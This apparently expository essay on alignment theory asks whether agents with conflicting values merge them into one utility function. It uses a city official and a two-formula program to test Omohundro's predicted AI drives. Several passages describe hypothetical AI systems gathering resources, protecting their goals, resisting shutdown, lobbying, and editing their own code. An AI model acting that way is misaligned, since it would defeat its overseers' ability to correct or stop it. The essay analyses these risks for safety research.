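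Ruthenis had argued that people who face a moral conflict may hesitate but do choose, so we can model them as maximizing the sum of two utility functions. Ngo thought this only moved the problem to the choice of weights. Many people think it is right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever and wrong to push someone in front of it. They also think it makes no moral difference whether you use a lever or your hands.

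Whether Dai's procedure is good enough depends on what determines an impulse's strength. If its strength always reflects the same weights, the agent already has a fixed exchange rate and nothing needs to merge. If it depends on which office the official is in, she will keep her two ceilings and go on wasting money. She then has the reason to change that Grace described, which is not a desire for simplicity.

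Some people may also want to settle their preferences because they dislike leaving them unsettled. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* models this dislike, which may be of unsettled preferences themselves or of their effects. Dai suggested other motives for preferring simple values. Moral philosophers may gain status by proposing simple theories, and simple values are easier to show off to a community. People may also have learned to like simplicity from science, where it works well, and then applied it to values, where it may not. Dai wasn't sure that any of these motives would apply to AI.

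Even people who claim to follow one principle may not have merged their values. Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, observed that many self-described hardcore utilitarians seem to have a verbal part of the mind that conflicts with other parts and sometimes suppresses them. He also doubts that the brain has a special process for systematizing values. He thinks it runs models at many levels of abstraction, with each level constantly adjusting to those above and below. Ngo replied that this doesn't explain why some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence. He doesn't think people should systematize their values completely, and said that finding the right amount would require a better theory of minds and morality.

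Kulveit's observation fits alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's argument in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) that a human value is not a single piece of brain matter, concept or plan. For example, someone who meets an old friend may feel a rush of warmth that soon fades, because the habits that made up the friendship are gone. If values are spread through the mind like this, adopting a principle changes only part of them. The official might cite her years-of-life rule in every report and still approve expensive schemes for frail patients she has met. Benson-Tilsen allows that a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking, which might make them easier to replace.

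### Agreeing in advance

An agent could also merge its values by making a deal between them. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) considers an agent whose parts can each veto a change. Wentworth had argued in *Why Subagents?* that such an agent can be safe from exploitation without maximizing any utility function. Soares convinced him that he had overlooked contracts between the parts.

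Their example is two people choosing a pizza topping, but the official's two formulas work the same way. Suppose the city combines her jobs, and she changes an existing arrangement only if the change scores better on both formulas. Half the time, she has already funded a scheme that saves one life for $7 million and could cancel it for a full refund. The other half, she has funded nothing and could save one life for $3 million. Cancelling scores worse on the clinic formula and funding scores worse on the roads formula, so she never changes anything, even though both formulas rank saving a life for $3 million above saving one for $7 million.

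She can do better by deciding in advance to cancel the expensive scheme and fund the cheap one. She will still end up with no scheme half the time, but the other half she will save a life for $3 million instead of $7 million. Her average score rises from −2.5 to −0.5 on the roads formula and from 0.5 to 2.5 on the clinic formula.

This depends on how often each case occurs. If she has a 10% chance of being able to cancel and a 90% chance of being offered the cheap scheme, the same agreement is worse by the roads formula. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. She could draw lots in advance to give herself a one in nine chance of funding the cheap scheme if it is offered.

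| Policy | One life for $7 million | No scheme | One life for $3 million | Roads score | Clinic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10% | 90% | 0% | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Always cancel, always fund | 0% | 10% | 90% | −0.9 | 4.5 |
| Always cancel, fund one time in nine | 0% | 90% | 10% | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent can gain in this way whenever it prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. They expect the agent to keep making agreements until no such cases remain, and they show that a utility function then fits its choices. Their method numbers each outcome by its place in the ranking, so it doesn't determine how the agent should compare lotteries.

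The argument holds only if the parts expect the same offers, can make binding commitments and reach a deal. They must also look ahead when they make the contract, although in the basic model they ignore the future when considering each trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this combination is odd, but it makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the agent's preferences beforehand. If the parts always look ahead, they need a policy that can respond to new information rather than a fixed ranking.

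It is also debatable whether the contract is an improvement for an agent that simply has no preference in the disputed cases. When the two cases are equally likely, the official ends up either with no scheme instead of the $7 million one, or with the $3 million scheme instead of none. She has no preference in either comparison, so the contract improves her overall chances but never gives her an outcome she prefers to the one she would have had. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires her to prefer the better chances, in which case she should sign. They reject a rival principle, which would let her decline on the grounds that declining could never leave her with an outcome she likes less.

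### Planning without filling the gaps

Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only a shortsighted veto rule. An agent that looks ahead can avoid these losses without a contract. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves this for an agent that compares whole plans, discards any plan that is worse than another, and chooses freely among the rest. The proof covers agents uncertain about what will happen.

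When the official's two cases are equally likely, she has four plans:

| Plan | Roads score | Clinic score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the $7 million scheme, decline the $3 million one | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Cancel the $7 million scheme, fund the $3 million one | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Keep the $7 million scheme, fund the $3 million one | −3 | 3 |
| Cancel the $7 million scheme, decline the $3 million one | 0 | 0 |

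The plan at the top scores worse than the one below it on both formulas, so she discards it. None of the other three beats another on both, so she may pick any of them without deciding what a life is worth.

But whichever she picks, her choices will fit a single price per life, as they did under Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. An agent that follows Petersen's rule might therefore end up acting as if it had complete preferences.

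Petersen answers with the example of a mule that is hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay, because it is carrying out a plan it picked arbitrarily. Petersen also considers agents that face choices they hadn't imagined, where past decisions can rule out some of the current options. He proves a limit on how many gaps in an agent's preferences this can close, so some always remain.

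A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule fills all the gaps in an agent's preferences at the start. This seems largely right for choices the agent foresees, because a plan could commit the official to one price for her whole career. But she could have picked a different price, and would have had no objection to it. Whether the gaps get filled matters to Thornley because he hopes to build AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down. If such a system filled that gap, it might start to resist shutdown.

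### Parts that protect themselves

A contract has to offer something to every part of the agent, but systematization can leave some parts with almost nothing. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever that is useful. If the person could foresee this, their concern for honesty would be a reason not to become a utilitarian.

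In a later post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo gives this kind of resistance as one reason AI systems might not end up with a single simple goal. He draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with almost any goal have a reason to preserve it. On this view, an intelligent agent may remain a coalition whose parts cooperate but keep their own goals.

Such a coalition might not maximize expected utility. Suppose it can satisfy only one of two equally influential parts. It might be indifferent between their favourite options but prefer to toss a coin, so that each part has a chance. This violates Independence, which requires it to be indifferent between the coin toss and either option.

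The parts could end the coalition by choosing one at random to take charge permanently, but they may do better by cooperating. In the earlier example where a compromise gave each of two parts 0.6, a random leader would take 1 and leave the other with nothing, so each part would expect only 0.5. The parts could also permanently agree on fixed weights, which would turn the coalition into a single maximizer. They therefore seem most likely to keep bargaining if they can't commit to such an agreement, or don't trust it to protect them in situations they can't foresee.

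### Telling the results apart

The official could end up with one utility function, a coalition of two concerns, or her original ceilings plus some rules for conflicts. One such rule might be that the ceiling of the office that owns an ambulance applies to every trade involving it. Any of these three outcomes could protect her from the ambulance dealer, so we can't tell them apart by checking whether she still loses money.

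We could learn more by sending her to the harbour, where she has never worked, or by asking her to divide a grant between the roads and the clinic. The city could also vary what happens to the grant if she doesn't decide, for example by giving it all to the roads one year and to the clinic the next.

| Result | Price per life at the harbour | Effect of changing who gets the grant if she fails to decide |
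|---|---|---|
| One utility function of lives and money | The same as in her other jobs | None |
| A coalition that still bargains | Depends on what each part stands to gain or lose | Her division shifts towards whichever side would get the grant |
| Two ceilings with rules for conflicts | Unsettled, or copied from the office that the harbour most resembles | None, unless one of her rules mentions it |

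The grant is a useful test because a single maximizer can ignore an outcome it will never allow. In a coalition, however, the side that would get the grant has less to lose if the parts can't agree, so it can demand more. A coalition that had signed a permanent contract would pass as a single maximizer, but only in situations the contract covered.

The agent may also have gaps in its preferences that it has never filled. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* counts an agent as preferring one option to another if it would always choose it, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. To distinguish a gap from indifference, we could improve one option slightly, such as by adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg, and see whether the agent still chooses at random. If we watched one official for a year, we might miss the gap, because she could pick a plan at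 random in January and stick to it. With a language model, researchers can offer many fresh copies the same first choice. If some copies plan around a low price per life and others around a high one, and each then keeps to its price, the model has learned to avoid waste without merging its values.

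## Which predictions about utility maximizers carry over

An agent whose values never merge may still do many of the things that people fear from an agent with one goal. The best-known list of these behaviors is in Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

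Omohundro's standard example is a robot that maximizes the number of chess games it wins. Four of his predictions matter here, and his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the fullest reasons for them.

- Gathering resources: money and computing power would help the robot win more games, and they help with almost any other goal too.
- Keeping its goal unchanged: if someone altered the robot's goal to include checkers, it would play less chess. By its present goal, that is a loss.
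- Avoiding shutdown: a robot that is off wins no games.
- Coordinating all its actions towards one end: if an hour of computing would win more games when spent on openings than on endgames, the robot gains by moving the hour. It should keep moving resources until an extra unit would do equally well everywhere.

Omohundro allows some exceptions to the second prediction. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he mentions an agent that adds a taste for revenge to its utility function and lets others see it, to deter attacks. Some people also doubt the predictions as a whole, even for a single maximizer. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading attempts to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power face five challenges. Even if all four predictions are right about an agent with one utility function, some of them may fail for an agent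 with several.

### Three versions of one program

Suppose the city gives both of the official's jobs to a computer program. The program ranks outcomes by 2*L* − *M* in roads sessions and by 8*L* − *M* in clinic sessions, where *L* is lives saved and *M* is money spent, both counted across the whole city. In each session, it skilfully does whatever scores best on that session's formula.

In the first version, the program starts each session with a fresh budget and no memory, and nothing it does in one session can affect another. It might still buy computing time in the morning to find better schemes by the evening, and it would resist a shutdown at noon. But it can't save money for next week, and it can do nothing about a shutdown or a new formula that takes effect after the session ends.

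In the second version, money and equipment carry over between sessions, but the program always plans as if it will keep using its current formula. On Monday, in a roads session, it puts $7 million aside for a cheap scheme that will be ready next month. On Tuesday, in a clinic session, it spends the $7 million on a scanner that saves one life. The savings tend to go to whichever session has the higher ceiling, and the program can lose money in the ways described earlier.

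In every session, this second version gathers resources, because money is useful under either formula, and resists shutdown for a similar reason. Someone who watched it do both all week could easily conclude that it had one goal. But it doesn't defend all of its values. In a roads session, it would resist an engineer who tried to change the roads formula, but it would let her rewrite the clinic formula, because it doesn't expect to use that one.

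In the third version, the program knows which session comes next and can influence what happens there, so keeping money is no longer always a good idea. Suppose a roads session is about to end with $7 million left, and the program predicts that it will spend the money on the scanner in tomorrow's clinic session. The roads formula scores the scanner at 2 − 7 = −5 and a road scheme that saves two lives for $7 million at 4 − 7 = −3, so the program funds the road scheme today. It pays $3.5 million per life, well above its roads ceiling of $2 million, to keep the money from going to the clinic.

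Its attitude to shutdown also depends on the session. Suppose each roads session brings a crossing that saves two lives for $1 million and barriers that save one life for $5 million, while each clinic session brings a scanner that saves one life for $7 million. These are the scores for one session of each kind:

| What happens to the program | Schemes it funds | Roads score | Clinic score |
|---|---|---|---|
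| Nobody interferes | Crossing, scanner | −2 | 16 |
| Someone switches it off for good | None | 0 | 0 |
| It uses the roads formula in every session | Crossing | 3 | 15 |
| It uses the clinic formula in every session | Crossing, barriers, scanner | −5 | 19 |

In a roads session, the program would rather be shut down than continue as it is, because under the roads formula the scanner does more harm than the crossing does good. It might therefore help an engineer who came to switch it off, whereas in a clinic session it would resist. In either session, though, its first choice would be to use that session's formula all the time.

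The next table applies the four predictions to all three versions.

| Prediction | Sealed sessions | Shared resources, no foresight | Foresight and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers resources | Only what it can use before the session ends | In every session, though it may later spend them on something else | Only if the current formula favours how it will use them |
| Keeps its goal unchanged | Only until the session ends | Protects the current formula from outsiders but not from the next session | Protects the current formula from outsiders and from other sessions |
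| Avoids shutdown | Only until the session ends | In every session | In some sessions but perhaps not in others |
| Coordinates all its actions | Within each session | Within each session | Across sessions only if it can make and enforce a deal, or if one formula takes over |

### Binding a later self

The third version is in the position of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would draw him to a beach where earlier sailors had died. He wanted to hear it anyway, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. He also stopped their ears with wax, so they could hear neither the song nor his new orders.

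Strotz had described this kind of precommitment as a way to keep to a plan. The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in the contest between the two sides. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), he suggested that people manage their own later behaviour much as they would manage somebody else's. For example, many Americans saved for Christmas in special bank accounts that sometimes paid less interest than ordinary ones, because the bank protected the money from the savers themselves. The program has a similar reason to lock up its $7 million before a clinic session. On the roads formula, it should pay up to $5 million to do so, because it would lose that much if it let the scanner go ahead.

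Different values at different times don't always lead to this kind of conflict. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Schelling contrasts two hotel guests who know they will want to watch a film tonight. One makes sure his room has a television, and the other would pay extra for a room where it is disconnected. The first guest treats tonight's preference as one to satisfy, as if an overall manager were dealing fairly with all his moods. The second has no such manager, so Schelling expects his two sides to play a strategic game against each other, with no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

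The program has this problem because each of its formulas covers what happens in both jobs, just as both sides of Bensinger's werewolf cared about the same switch. A maximizer with one goal has to protect it only from outsiders, but the third version of the program also has to protect each formula from its own actions under the other. Omohundro made a related point when he said that global irrationality often comes from a conflict between "local rationalities".

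A binding works only if the later self can't undo it. Schelling points out that American law doesn't let people make enforceable promises to themselves. Someone can check into a health farm and ask the staff to keep him there until he has lost weight, but they have to let him leave if he changes his mind. He can bind himself by joining the army, because the army has its own legal interest in holding him to the contract. The program has the same problem when it signs an order on Monday that it has the authority to cancel on Tuesday. To bind itself, it needs a lock it can't open or another party who must agree to the cancellation.

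People can sometimes restrain themselves without outside help. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) assume that people remember their past motives imperfectly, and so judge their own willpower by what they did. A single lapse then becomes a precedent that weakens later restraint, which gives people a reason to avoid the first one. This could work for the program only if it kept records between sessions and if, in the clinic, it valued the restraint that a lapse would weaken. But the clinic formula favors more spending in later clinic sessions, so the risk of setting a precedent for spending would do little to deter it.

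### When one set of values could take over

*Precommitment, self-management, the multiple self* reprints a 1978 passage in which Schelling observes that a person's "straight" self may usually be in command, but the wayward self needs only occasional control to ruin the straight self's plans. For example, someone who has gone without cigarettes for a month can buy a packet in five minutes.

The timing of the decisions may matter more. As a boy, Schelling wanted to toughen himself for Antarctic exploration, so he went to bed with one blanket too few. He woke in the night too cold to fetch the blanket, and resolved to put it back the next day. But at bedtime he was warm again and dreaming of Antarctica, so he left it off. The warm self got its way every night because the choice always came up at bedtime. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Schelling cites, proposed that usually only one of the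 two selves plans ahead while the other is absorbed in the present, which would also give one of them a lasting advantage.

One side can win permanently only by making a change that the other can't reverse. Schelling mentions brain surgery as a way for people to alter their motives permanently. A program that could edit its own code might delete one of its formulas. Suppose it has a 10% chance of deleting the clinic formula in each roads session, and a 1% chance of deleting the roads formula in each clinic session. The sessions alternate, starting with roads. The chance that both formulas survive is 0.9 · 0.99 = 0.891 after one session of each kind, and about 10% after 20 of each. The probability that the roads formula is eventually the only one left is 0.1/(1 − 0.891), or about 92%.

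If these chances never change, one formula is certain to take over eventually, however small the chances are. The program would then be a single maximizer, and all four predictions would apply to it. Which formula survived would depend on which session gave better access to the code, and the program might never have weighed one formula against the other. Engineers could prevent the takeover by keeping the code out of reach or restoring deleted formulas from a backup. The program might also reach a deal of the kind described in the previous section. Schelling thought bargains would be difficult for selves who are never present at the same time, though he could imagine each appointing a lawyer to negotiate for it.

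### One context can be enough

Sealed sessions limit the drives only if the sessions are short. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. But suppose the program could spend ten days setting up extra computers that would save it one day's work in every five. Fifty days after finishing, it would have saved as much time as the setup took. The program would therefore have strong reason to set up the computers in a five-year session, but none in a one-day session.

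What the program controls and what its formula covers also matter. If it can only choose the cheapest of ten designs for a crossing, extra money and influence are of little use to it. If it controls most of the city's budget and counts every life that traffic could affect, it has reason to buy land, lobby politicians, and stop anyone from switching it off or changing its formula. Over a five-year session it would also coordinate everything it did, and the people of the city could not tell it apart from an agent that would pursue the same goal forever. The clinic session in the sixth year would not bring back a hospital that the program had demolished for a bypass.

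An agent that pursues no single goal across contexts can therefore still show all four predicted behaviours throughout a single context. It can also do lasting damage in a short context if it already has enough power when the context starts.

### Weakly goal-directed systems

In each session, the program looks for whatever scores best. Grace doubts that capable AI systems have to do this even within one kind of task. She calls machines *pseudo-agents* if they push towards goals without maximizing a utility function. Exact maximization takes too much computation for any real system, so everything that pursues goals, including a person, is at best a pseudo-agent. *Weak pseudo-agents* make some outcome much more likely, but they don't search for new ways to bring it about or modify themselves to pursue it more consistently.

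Grace describes a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if–then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". The robot reliably gets the house tidy, but it wouldn't find a strange new way to do so, and it wouldn't protect itself from shutdown unless one of its rules happened to have that effect. She also imagines systems that plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but never develop technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because that isn't part of the pattern of behaviour their designers gave them.

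She thinks that buyers may prefer such systems. If a maximizer with a slightly wrong goal does great damage, it will also cause smaller problems for its owner, who then has a reason to choose something less thorough. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers don't need to build AI systems whose long-term goals would be safe to optimize extremely hard, because they don't need systems that optimize that way.

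Weak pursuit of a goal is different from having different goals in different contexts. The tidying robot could have the same target in every house and still have none of Omohundro's drives, while the program has two formulas and still has all of those drives in a long session. So if Grace is right about future systems, they will be less dangerous mainly because they don't search hard within a context, however many goals they have across contexts.

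*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* replies that weak pseudo-agents will be only a first generation, and that the most capable systems will become so by repeatedly modifying themselves. Grace had argued that such changes needn't lead to coherence. For instance, an agent might rank apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. Lowering oranges to the level of pears would still leave a cycle. The reply is that a clever system won't keep making failed fixes like this forever. It will stop only when it sees nothing left to correct, and by then it will look coherent to us as well.

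That is plausible for the third version of the program, which has a motive in every session to get rid of the other formula. It doesn't follow for the sealed version, where no change lasts beyond the session, or for the tidying robot, which has no rule that leads it to examine itself. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* accepts that if many weak systems build their successors gradually, demand for trustworthy and reliable products may matter more than pressure towards coherence.

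The same post argues that systems with only short-term aims are unstable if they can modify themselves, because any long-term aims will grow stronger over time. It offers little evidence, but the claim is worth taking seriously because if some part of a system cares about the distant future, only that part has a motive to shape what the system becomes. That part would have the same advantage over the others that Elster's forward-looking self has over one that lives in the moment.

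Other critics reply that people will want AI to do things that nobody yet knows how to do, such as preventing every disease. No list of if–then rules written in advance could do that, so the system would have to search for new methods, and many of the methods that work would involve gathering resources or influencing people. They add that one developer might be enough to build a system that searches this hard. This seems the stronger reply, since it doesn't depend on self-modification. But the system would need to search hard only in the context where it worked on the problem. It could have Omohundro's drives during a ten-year medical project and still follow simple rules whenever it tidied a house.
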